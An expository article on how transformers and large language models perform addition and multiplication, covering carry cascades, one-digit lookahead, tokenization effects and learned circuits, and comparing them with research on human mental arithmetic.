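Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble", and note that some of the Llama neurons in the heuristics study look unlike any they found in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues limit their claim to models that put several digits into one token. They say that a model that reads and writes single digits might lead to a different conclusion, because human methods depend on separating a number into digits.

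## Carrying and long numbers

Llama 3 produces 95 as a single token, but longer answers need several. It writes 10002 as "100" followed by "02", while models that use one token per digit need five forward passes. In both cases the model writes the leading digits first, even though they can depend on a carry from the later digits.

Two sums that differ in a single digit show the problem:

| Column | 4443 + 5555: digits add to | Carry in | Digit written | 4447 + 5555: digits add to | Carry in | Digit written |
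|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousands | – | 0 | none | – | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ones | 8 | – | 8 | 12 | – | 2 |

The sum 4567 + 5431 is 9998 and involves no carry. In 4567 + 5435, the ones digits add up to 12 and carry a 1 to the tens, which then add up to 10 and carry a 1 to the hundreds, and so on up to a new leading digit, giving 10002. This chain of carries is called a carry cascade. When a model writes the answer from left to right, whether its first digit should be 9 or 1 depends on the ones column.

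Write $t_i$ for the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counting from 0 on the right, and $c_i$ for the carry into that column. Then

$$c_{i+1} = \lfloor (t_i + c_i)/10 \rfloor.$$

A column with digit sum $t_i \ge 10$ always sends a carry to the left, and one with $t_i \le 8$ never does. When $t_i = 9$, the outcome depends on the columns further right. Ten of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, so in random sums the neighbouring column determines the carry 90% of the time, and the nearest two columns determine it 99% of the time. A model can therefore do well on random sums without learning to follow a long cascade of carries.

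### Small transformers trained on addition

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit addition alone, using one token per digit. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, far too few for the model to memorise every answer.

During training, the loss for each answer digit fell on its own schedule, which suggested that the network treats the digits as separate tasks. The attention patterns agree. After the "=", the heads move through the pairs of digits from left to right, and at each position they collect what the network needs for one answer digit. For a digit in the middle of the answer, they divide the work like this:

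- One head takes the digit's own column and finds $t_i \bmod 10$.
- Another takes the next column to the right and finds whether it adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The third goes one column further and finds whether that one adds up to 10 or more.

The MLP combines the three results, which have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez think it stores the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. In their ablations on sums without carries, removing the head for the digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08.

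This rule checks only two columns to the right. In 4447+5555, the thousands, hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9. The tens column carries only because the units column does, but the rule for the thousands digit doesn't reach the units, so it writes 9 instead of 0. Applied to every column, the rule gives 9002. The network uses a somewhat better method for the first two digits, which Quirke and Barez did not work out. They predicted such failures from the mechanism and then found them. The network could handle 45+55=100, but its loss was high on 445+555=1000.

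Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, removed this weakness by using two or three layers and altering 60% of the training problems to include hard cases, for instance by changing digits so that columns add up to 9. Of their 46 models, 29 got fewer than 10 in a million test problems wrong.

From the accurate models they derived a method that works from left to right and still gets cascades right. It gives each column one of three labels:

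$$ST_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_i \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } t_i \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } t_i = 9 \end{cases}$$

$U$ stands for "uncertain". The ones column is never uncertain, because no column can carry into it, so a sum of 9 there is labeled 0. The method then replaces each $U$ with the nearest 1 or 0 to its right. After that, each column's label is the carry it sends to the left.

The labels for 4447+5555 are $U, U, U, 1$. Each $U$ becomes a 1, so all four carries are 1. For 4443+5555 the labels are $U, U, U, 0$, and all four carries are 0. In principle the network can compute the labels and carries while it reads the second number, before it writes anything.

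Quirke and colleagues used patching to test the method in four of the models. When they swapped in activations from a problem that differed only in the deciding carry, the affected answer digit changed and the others did not. Swaps that left the carry the same did not have this effect. Unlike the derived method, the models work out a long cascade only when they are about to write the digit, with a delay of two tokens in five- and six-digit models and three in eight-digit ones. The researchers also found no head that picks out the deciding column.

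Subtraction has the same structure. A column needs to borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one. If the two are equal, it needs to borrow only if the column to its right does. In 7444−2445=4999, for example, the borrow runs from the ones to the thousands. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger network and trained it on 80% subtractions and 20% additions. The best six-digit model made no mistakes on either operation in tests. In one model of this kind, 42 of the 48 copied components took part in addition after training, 40 in subtraction with a positive result and 29 in subtraction with a negative result, so many did several jobs. Components that had computed the sum of two digits typically also learned to compute their difference in both directions. When the researchers kept resetting the copied parts to their original weights, accuracy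 fell.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, rewrite the rules of arithmetic as functions of digit pairs, since attention heads can collect such pairs in parallel. Their formula for an answer digit in addition amounts to

$$s_i = \left(t_i + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{i-1} + \lfloor t_{i-2}/10 \rfloor}{10} \right\rfloor\right) \bmod 10.$$

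The formula covers three columns, like the rule that Quirke and Barez found, and it also gives 9002 for 4447+5555 instead of 10002. It would be wrong on about 1.35% of random five-digit sums. Qiu and colleagues' own one-layer transformers got 89.1% of additions right with one head, 98.7% with two, 99.9% with three and 100% with four. If these tests used five-digit sums, as the main experiments did, the networks with three or more heads must handle some cascades that the formula misses.

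All of these networks are small and learned only arithmetic. Quirke and colleagues say they do not claim that large language models use the same method.

### One digit of lookahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one digit ahead. For the hundreds digit of 147+255, a model would take the tens into account but not the ones. The tens add up to 9, so it would have to guess whether they carry.

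They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write single digits, and Llama-3-8B. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit, a linear probe could read the tens digit of the answer fairly well, but it found the ones digit less than 24% of the time (guessing would give 10%). The researchers then wrote 100 sums for each of five situations and measured how often the hundreds digit was right:

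| Situation | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Ones carry into the tens only | 236+125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens carry into the hundreds | 252+163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Ones carry through the tens into the hundreds | 246+155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256+142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma have trouble only in the last two situations, where one digit of lookahead isn't enough. Llama has no trouble because it writes all three digits as one token. When Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama six-digit numbers, which it splits into two tokens, its accuracy dropped sharply on sums like 111,382+111,634, where the carry starts two columns to the right of the boundary between the tokens.

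The hypothesis predicts which sums are hard, but not quite how hard they are. Random guessing would get 50% right in the last two rows, but the models got 71% to 86%. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% overall for the first digit, close to the 97.5% and 98.0% that Mistral and Gemma reached with one solved example in the prompt. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally frequent. Since 9 is actually the most frequent, random guessing would give about 95%.

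A noisy estimate of the carry would explain the difference. *The Shape of Addition* proposed that Qwen3-4B estimates a continuous "carry potential" and makes mistakes when this value is close to a whole number. For the hundreds column, the value is 0.9+0.12 = 1.02 in 147+255 and 0.9+0.08 = 0.98 in 256+142. With the noise measured in Qwen, this predicts an accuracy of about 69% for the cascades and 80% for the sums without a carry. These figures are rough because the noise was measured in a different model, but they are closer to the measured accuracies than the 50% expected from guessing. If the estimate is noisy, 149+259 (1.08) should also be easier than 147+253 (1.00), whereas a model that looks only one digit ahead would guess on both. The published results are averages, which can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

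Adding more numbers makes the carry less predictable. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and a column sum of 28 can produce a carry of 2 or 3. The next table compares the predicted accuracy for the first digit of the answer with the models' accuracy after one solved example.

| Three-digit numbers added | Largest carry | Predicted | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
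| 3 | 2 | 92.8% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 82.6% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

Accuracy declines roughly as predicted. Gemma's accuracy is slightly above the figure that Baeumel and colleagues intended as an upper limit, and Mistral's is well below it. The researchers did not test larger models, which may look more digits ahead.

### Where the tokens begin and end

The tokenizer determines which columns of the operands and the answer line up. Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left. In 4447+5555=10002, the operands become 444 and 7, and 555 and 5, so the first token of each covers the thousands, hundreds and tens. The first token of the answer is 100, which covers the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds. In 4443+5555=9998, the answer splits into 999 and 8, so its first token covers the same columns as the first tokens of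 the operands.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured how the direction of digit grouping affects arithmetic accuracy in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using numbers with 7 to 9 digits. They forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right by adding commas, as in 8,302,080. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain did not come only from commas being familiar. Adding extra tokens without changing the grouping did not help.

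When digits were grouped into tokens from the left, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right if the answer was longer than both operands. In its wrong answers of the correct length, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was always wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were off by one, usually in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token is added.

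GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and the effect was already smaller in GPT-4. In Baeumel and colleagues' later test with Llama 3, the tokens of the six-digit operands and answers line up, but carries that cascade across the token boundary still cause errors. Aligning the tokens therefore doesn't remove the need to look ahead for carries.

### Ones first, or step by step

If a model writes the ones digit first, it no longer needs to follow a cascade. By the time it reaches a column, it can see the answer digit $s_i$ that it wrote for the column to the right, and

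$$c_{i+1} = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad t_i > s_i.$$

In the tens column of 4447+5555 the digits add up to 9 and the model has written 0, so the column must have carried. In 4443+5555 it has written 9, so it did not. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) makes this argument for diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. However long the cascade is, each carry requires only one column and one digit that is already on the page. (If that digit is wrong, the next carry may be wrong too.)

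Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of digit order on multiplication by a single digit, which also produces chains of carries. With three heads, their transformer got 89.8% right in the usual order and 99.8% with the answer reversed. Reversal lowered accuracy on long division from 65.1% to 30.1% in their deeper networks. Division starts from the leading digit, so the usual order already suits it.

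Writing out the steps also makes carrying easier. A model can work through the columns from the right, record each carry as a token, and copy out the answer in the usual order at the end. Each forward pass then has little to compute, and attention can retrieve the carry from the text. But adding 30-digit numbers takes dozens of steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

### Long sums in recent models

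Models that have no trouble with 36+59 still make mistakes on long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding two numbers. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code was the exception. Newer models may do better.

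*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that the accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek followed a regular curve as the numbers got longer, but Gemini Pro's did not. When the prompt made the models split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the accuracy of all three followed the curve. This may be because Gemini Pro uses different methods for different lengths when the prompt doesn't specify one.

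Prompting a model to write out its steps can improve its answers even when many of the steps are wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 35-digit sums with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. The model got 26% right when it answered directly, 14% with a chain-of-thought prompt (one that asks for reasoning in words) and 39% when the prompt made it add one column at a time. With the column prompt, the carry the model wrote down was right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value.

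In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 15% of 15-digit sums and none of the 20-digit ones when it used a chain of thought. On the 20-digit sums, 19 of 20 attempts reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without a final answer. An AI agent then wrote an addition circuit directly into the weights, and the modified model got every test sum right up to 30 digits without written steps. But the circuit can fail when 5 to 8 neighbouring columns each add up to 9. This happens in any given five columns in only one in 100,000 random sums, so a random test is unlikely to reveal the problem.

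Long carry chains may stop being the hard case when a model writes its steps well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared three versions of a model that writes out its additions. The three versions got 96.8% to 100% of problems right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% on the hardest problems, which contained digits that suggest carrying but form no long chain.

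### How far "models do not carry" is true

Any method needs information about the carry to get both 4443+5555 and 4447+5555 right. So the claim that models do not carry can only be about how they get this information.

For short sums with a one-token answer, the magnitude pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku includes the carry in its estimate of the total. Researchers have found no separate step in which the model adds a 1 to the tens.

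Small transformers trained on addition can learn to carry. Quirke and colleagues studied networks that do this, and Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found two-layer models in which the first layer adds the digits in each column, the second layer's attention determines which columns need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it.

General-purpose models that write long answers in several tokens carry only partly. A probe can estimate carry information in Qwen3-4B, and Mistral and Gemma reliably include a carry from the neighbouring column. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence for the staged method in three language models with 7 billion parameters. But the errors on cascades show that these models don't reliably pass a carry along a chain of columns within one forward pass, whereas the school method is designed to carry along the whole chain. A model that writes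 out correct column-by-column steps does carry in the ordinary sense, but it does so in its text, regardless of how its layers add each pair of digits.

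## Multiplication

Adding two numbers never carries more than 1 from one column to the next. Multiplying them can carry much more, because each column adds up several products of digits. For 36×59 there are four of these partial products:

$$36 \times 59 = (6\times 9) + (3\times 9 + 6\times 5)\times 10 + (3\times 5)\times 100 = 54 + 570 + 1500 = 2124.$$

The ones column adds up to 54, which gives the digit 4 and a carry of 5. The tens column adds up to 27+30+5 = 62, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 6. The hundreds column adds up to 15+6 = 21, which gives the first two digits.

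Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the general rule like this, with digits counted from 0 on the right:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k/10 \rfloor.$$

Here $s_k$ is the sum of the products in column $k$, $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to its right, and $c_k$ is the answer digit. The running sum $\hat{c}_k$ (54, 62 and 21 in the example) determines both the digit and the next carry.

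With two four-digit numbers there are 16 partial products. The formula gives these counts:

| Answer digit, from the right | Products in its own column | Products that can affect it | Largest carry into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| $c_2$ | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| $c_3$ | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| $c_4$ | 3 | 13 | 35 |
| $c_5$ | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| $c_6$ | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| $c_7$ | 0 | 16 | 9 |

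The leading digits depend on the most products of digits, but a rough estimate is often enough to find them. For 1736×2459 = 4,268,824, the estimate 1,700×2,500 = 4,250,000 gives the first two digits, 4 and 2. The last digit depends only on 6×9, but neither shortcut works for the middle digits.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on five-digit by five-digit multiplication are less accurate at answer digits where more intermediate products overlap, and least accurate at the two middle digits. When only the units digit of the second number could vary, accuracy was high at every position.

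### Small products in a single pass

Even when the answer is a single token, Llama-3-8B is less accurate at multiplication than at addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that its multiplication circuit needs more than three times as many attention heads as its addition circuit.

One likely reason is that a rough size and a last digit are rarely enough to identify a product. For a sum, rounding both operands to the nearest 5 is precise enough if the last digit is known. But for 36×24 = 864, the same rounding gives 35×25 = 875, and the nearest number ending in 4 is 874. An error of 1 in the first operand changes the answer by 24, so the model needs either a much finer estimate or more information about remainders. One of Llama's heuristic neurons for multiplication activates for results divisible by 8, which would help here because 864 is divisible by 8 and 874 is not. This is only a guess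 at why the model has such neurons.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a table of 100 entries covers every case. Models could store such entries much as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" for addition, but the attribution graphs provide little evidence on this. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for (4+5)×3 involves a single-digit factor, so it can't show how Haiku multiplies larger numbers.

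The circles used for addition also carry information useful for multiplication, such as the operands' last digits, but adding angles does not give the product. Adding the angles of 6 and 9 on the period-10 circle gives the last digit of 6+9. To get the last digit of 6×9, the model would have to multiply the angle of 9, which is 324°, by six. The result is 1,944°, or five full turns plus 144°, which is the position of 4. The model would therefore need a different operation for each multiplier.

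The patching results for GPT-J fit this. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix worked less well for multiplying a number by 1.5 than for addition, and its circles alone did no better than a smooth polynomial. This test is narrow, though, because one factor is always 1.5.

Circles can serve multiplication if the numbers sit on them in a different order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds this in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo a prime $p$. Every remainder except 0 is then a power of some number $g$, and multiplying two remainders adds their exponents:

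$$g^x \cdot g^y = g^{x+y}.$$

With $p=5$ and $g=2$, the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3 have the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. For 3×4, the exponents add up to 5, which is one full cycle of four plus 1, and $2^1=2$ is the remainder of 12. Earlier work ran the Fourier transform over the numbers in their usual order, and networks trained on this task seemed to use all frequencies at once, a messier method than the one for addition. According to the paper, this result came from the ordering. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups. The circles in language models follow the usual order, so they don't directly allow this shortcut.

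### Easy ends and hard middles

Early studies of longer products concluded that language models learn shortcuts instead of a method. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of the time got 55% and 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it did almost perfectly on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps didn't change this. They also saw no grokking when they continued for 420,000 training steps, far past the point where accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off.

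To predict which shortcuts a model would learn, they measured how much a few input digits $X$ reveal about an output digit $Y$:

$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, and the measure equals 1 when $X$ determines $Y$. It is high for the first digit of a product given the first digits of the operands, and for the last digit given the last digits. The models learned these patterns and often got those digits right even when the full answer was wrong.

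Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits, using between 6,480 and 64,800 examples. They then measured accuracy on each digit of the answer. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, which is what guessing would give.

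Models get the first and last digits of a product right more often than the middle digits. "Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic" explains this U-shaped accuracy by how well each answer digit can be predicted from only a few operand digits. The paper measures this by keeping a few operand digits, setting the others to zero, and counting how often the product still has the right digit in that place. In 27×38, keeping 7 and 8 always gives the correct last digit, 6. Keeping the leading digits is less reliable for the first digit. In 93×47, keeping 9 and 4 gives 3,600, which is close to 4,371 but starts with the wrong digit. For a middle digit, two operand digits are hardly ever enough. On this view, models first learn the rules that need the fewest digits and use more digits only when fewer are not enough.

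Deng and colleagues also tested whether the models use partial products. Fine-tuning on two-digit multiplication made both models better at partial products such as 7×38 or 20×30 when these were asked as separate questions. But fine-tuning the models on partial products first made them 0.2 to 20 percentage points worse at the full problems. The researchers conclude that the models don't calculate with partial products. This evidence is indirect, since a model could use partial products internally without benefiting from practice at writing them down.

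Dziri and colleagues add a theoretical argument. If a calculation has $n$ independent steps and each fails with probability $\epsilon$, then, leaving lucky recoveries aside, all of them succeed with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of 2% per step, a model has a 72% chance of getting all 16 partial products right. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance is 99.8%, so the argument that compounding errors make long multiplications fail depends on the assumption that training can't make the error rate $\epsilon$ very small. *Faith and Fate* reports that in four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one wrong step. It suggests that the model may have memorised these answers, but there are 810,000 such problems, and few of them can be common in ordinary text. The model may instead have worked out part of the answer without relying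 on the steps it wrote.

### One network, trained in two ways

The question of what a transformer can do at all needs an example that succeeds. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a way to produce one. They first train a model to write out the partial products before the answer. For 12×34, the steps are 48 and 360. Then they delete a few tokens from the beginning of the steps at each stage and continue training, until the model sees only the problem and the answer. To keep training stable, they reset the optimizer after each deletion and occasionally delete a few more tokens than the schedule requires. GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, gave these results:

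| Training method | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits | 7×7 digits | 9×9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps, which the model also writes in the test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Bai and colleagues studied the internals of a network in the smallest case where this works, multiplying two four-digit numbers. They trained a transformer with two layers and four heads from scratch on 80,800 problems, with numbers written starting from the ones digit. With gradual removal, it reached 100% accuracy. An identically sized network trained on the same problems with answers only got about 1% of them right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. Its accuracy remained at about 1% for 60 epochs, as did that of a network with 12 layers and eight heads.

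Both small networks have the same architecture, so the failing one lacks nothing that a solution requires except the right parameters.

### How the successful network multiplies

In the first layer, each head attends to one pair of digits at a time, one from each number. The network does this at many positions while it reads the problem and writes the first answer digits, so information about each pair is stored at an earlier position. To produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that store the pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues compare this to a tree of calculations in which early positions serve as a cache.

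For 1736×2459, the third digit from the right is 8, the last digit of the running sum 108. The second-layer heads read these positions, among others:

| Position they read | Digit pairs that the first layer collected there | Products |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 of 2459 | 7 and 9 | 63 |
| The 4 of 2459 | 3 and 5; 6 and 4 | 15; 24 |
| The first answer digit | 3 and 9; 6 and 5 | 27; 30 |

The first three products belong to the digit's own column and add up to 102. The other two, together with 6×9, determine the carry of 6. The paper's account of how the network gets 6×9 is less certain, but that product hardly affects this digit.

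Attention maps don't show whether the output depends on the tokens a head attends to, so Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time and measured the change in the logits of each answer digit. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to all the operand digits they should depend on, while in the failing network some of these dependencies were missing. A linear probe also recovered the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from the second layer of the successful network than from that of the failing one.

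A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors:

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j.$$

With ten possible digits on each side, this average produces 100 points, which form a Minkowski sum. Plotted in three dimensions, the points fall into ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster repeats the overall arrangement on a smaller scale. If $\alpha$ were exactly one half, the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) could land on the same point, but this would cause no error because their products are equal. The average identifies the two digits but doesn't multiply them. Later neurons have to turn the pairs into a sum such as 108. The paper doesn't trace that step and describes its reverse-engineering as partial.

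In the final layer, the digits form a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and each group sits on the corners of a regular pentagon. Digits that differ by 5, such as 3 and 8, sit at matching corners of the two pentagons. The prism combines the period-2 and period-5 components of the structure found in language models, applied here to single digits. Together with a constant and a period-10 circle, these components explain a median of 99% of the variation in the final layer across the test problems. In the failing network, the researchers saw no obvious pattern.

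### Helping training to find the solution

During training on answers alone, the last two digits and the first digit improved almost at once and $c_2$ improved later, but $c_3$ to $c_6$ never improved. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the model, and that the model at that point lacked the links between distant digits.

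They tested the diagnosis by adding a second goal to training. Alongside each answer digit, two heads in the second layer had to supply a value $z$ from which a linear readout predicts the running sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The same two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It built a similar tree of digit pairs, and one of its heads attended to all the necessary digits together. This is good evidence that the missing running sum was the obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't a general remedy, because someone has to know the right intermediate value and supply it.

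The network that succeeded also learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last. So a U-shaped accuracy curve doesn't by itself show that a model is learning only shortcuts, because the curve also appears in networks that go on to learn a complete method.

Later work found that less help can be enough. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026), Satariyan, Cousin and Biau trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit by four-digit problems, with only the answers, written leading digit first. With a space token between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. A single run without spaces got 1%. They suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to work out the next digit, whereas without spaces the same vector must represent one digit and predict another. They haven't tested this against other explanations,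 such as the extra positions allowing more computation. Spaces aren't always enough. Deng and colleagues also used them, with far fewer examples, and the middle digits still came out wrong.

The vectors at these spaces lie on a ring, ordered by the size of the carry coming into the column. To see whether the network uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues patched vectors between problems whose column sums nearly always matched but whose carries differed. If a column's products add up to 102, for example, a carry of 10 makes the digit 2 and a carry of 5 makes it 7. Replacing only the vector at the space before the fourth digit from the right, one layer before the end, switched that digit to the one for the other carry in 84% of cases. For the next digit to the left, the information first appeared at a neighbouring space and reached the digit's own space late. Because the column sums match,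 the test can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored running sum. The remaining errors were almost always off by 1, as they would be if the carry were slightly misread.

### Representing a solution and finding it

For numbers of a fixed length, the main obstacle is training, though larger models and more data also seem to help. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite MathGLM, an arithmetic model with 2 billion parameters that scored 95% on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit products without writing out intermediate steps. Their own GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only, scored 29%, compared with 1% for the small network of Bai and colleagues. The difference may be because GPT-2 Small was pre-trained and had ten times as many examples.

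Multiplying numbers longer than those in training is a separate problem. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the links between distant digits come from how researchers present the task, not from multiplication itself. Wei lays out two binary numbers as a grid in which each cell holds one partial product. A network with 321 parameters then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours until the answer appears in one column. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network solved every test problem on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

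This shows that each step of long multiplication can be local, but the grid already contains the partial products. The network also takes about $n+2$ steps for $n$-bit numbers, whereas a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Similarly, Deng, Choi and Shieber could not remove all the written steps from GPT-2 Small's multiplication of 11-digit numbers without losing accuracy.

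Older general-purpose models depended heavily on writing out the steps. GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit products right when it answered directly and 77% when given five worked examples that showed the steps. It got no nine-digit products right either way. Bai and colleagues note that some newer commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be calling an external tool.

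## How people do mental arithmetic, compared with the models

People can also add 36 and 59 in their heads without carrying a 1, by working out 36+60 and subtracting 1 to get 95. Psychologists have studied mental arithmetic since the early 1970s, mostly with single-digit sums and mostly by timing people. A sum appears on a screen, a voice-activated timer stops when the person answers, and the researchers infer the method from which sums take longest.

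### Larger sums take longer

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, timed 90 students on all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each. A week later the students solved each sum once more and described how they had done it.

| Type of sum | Mean time | Share that students said they simply remembered |
|---|---|---|
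| Ties, such as 6+6 | 831 ms | 97% |
| Other sums up to 10 | 921 ms | 80% |
| Other sums above 10 | 1,450 ms | 24% |

People took longer to add larger numbers, a pattern called the problem-size effect. On average, 5+7 took 1,741 ms, more than twice as long as 1+2. The tie 6+6 has the same answer but took only 842 ms. People also made errors on 4.8% of attempts at sums above 10, compared with 0.7% at sums up to 10.

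Groen and Parkman (1972) gave the first influential explanation of how people add small numbers. First-graders took about 410 ms longer to answer for each unit of the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up (4, 5, 6 for 2+4). Adults took only 20 ms longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults remember the answers and count only when memory fails, in about 5% of attempts. If adults counted at the children's speed on those attempts, their average time would rise by about 20 ms per unit, since 5% of 410 is about 20.

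Ashcraft and Battaglia (1978) found that the time people take to add two digits rises with the square of the sum. They proposed that people search a memorized table of the 100 basic facts, starting at 0+0 and slowing down as they move outwards. Hamann and Ashcraft (1986) found that larger sums appear less often in school textbooks, so people may be slower at them because they know them less well.

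The evidence for the square was thin. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) point out in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that it came from 12 people who judged each sum once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The sum and its square were also so closely correlated (0.966) that they were hard to tell apart in the data.

Another explanation for the problem-size effect is that similar facts interfere with each other. Zbrodoff (1995) tested this with letter sums such as A+3=D, because their difficulty depends on practice in the experiment, not years of schooling. Some people learned overlapping problems, such as M+2, M+3 and M+4, and others learned problems with nothing in common, such as A+2 and D+3. The effect appeared when the problems overlapped and people had practised some more than others.

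### Several strategies for the same sum

Siegler and Shrager (1984) proposed a model of how children choose between remembering an answer and working it out. In memory, each sum has links of different strengths to several possible answers, including wrong ones. The model then works roughly like this:

1. The child retrieves one answer. Stronger links make an answer more likely to come up.
2. If the link is stronger than a confidence threshold, the child gives that answer.
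3. If not, the child tries again, up to a set number of times.
4. After that, the child uses another method, such as counting.

Suppose that for 5+3, the answer 8 has 60% of the total strength, the threshold is 50% and the child tries at most three times. The child then has a $1-0.4^3$, or about 94%, chance of remembering 8. If 8 had only 40%, and no other answer had more, the child would always count. Every answer a child gives strengthens its link to the problem, even if it is wrong. Problems with larger sums therefore collect more competing answers, because children make more mistakes when they count further.

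Language models also assign probabilities to several candidate answers, but a model that answers in one token has to output a token even if 95 is only slightly more probable than 85. It can switch to another method only by writing out steps instead of answering directly.

Adults keep using several methods too. In Uittenhove and colleagues' study, when adults did not answer from memory, they usually split a number to reach 10 first, for example by solving 9+3 as (9+1)+2. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* explains that counting and splitting require a person to store interim results or keep track of the count, while remembering takes a single step. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, adults used an assigned method while also doing a memory task. Among the 29 participants in the analysis, remembering was faster than counting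 or splitting, which took about equally long. A heavier visual memory load slowed the participants.

### Remembering or counting very fast

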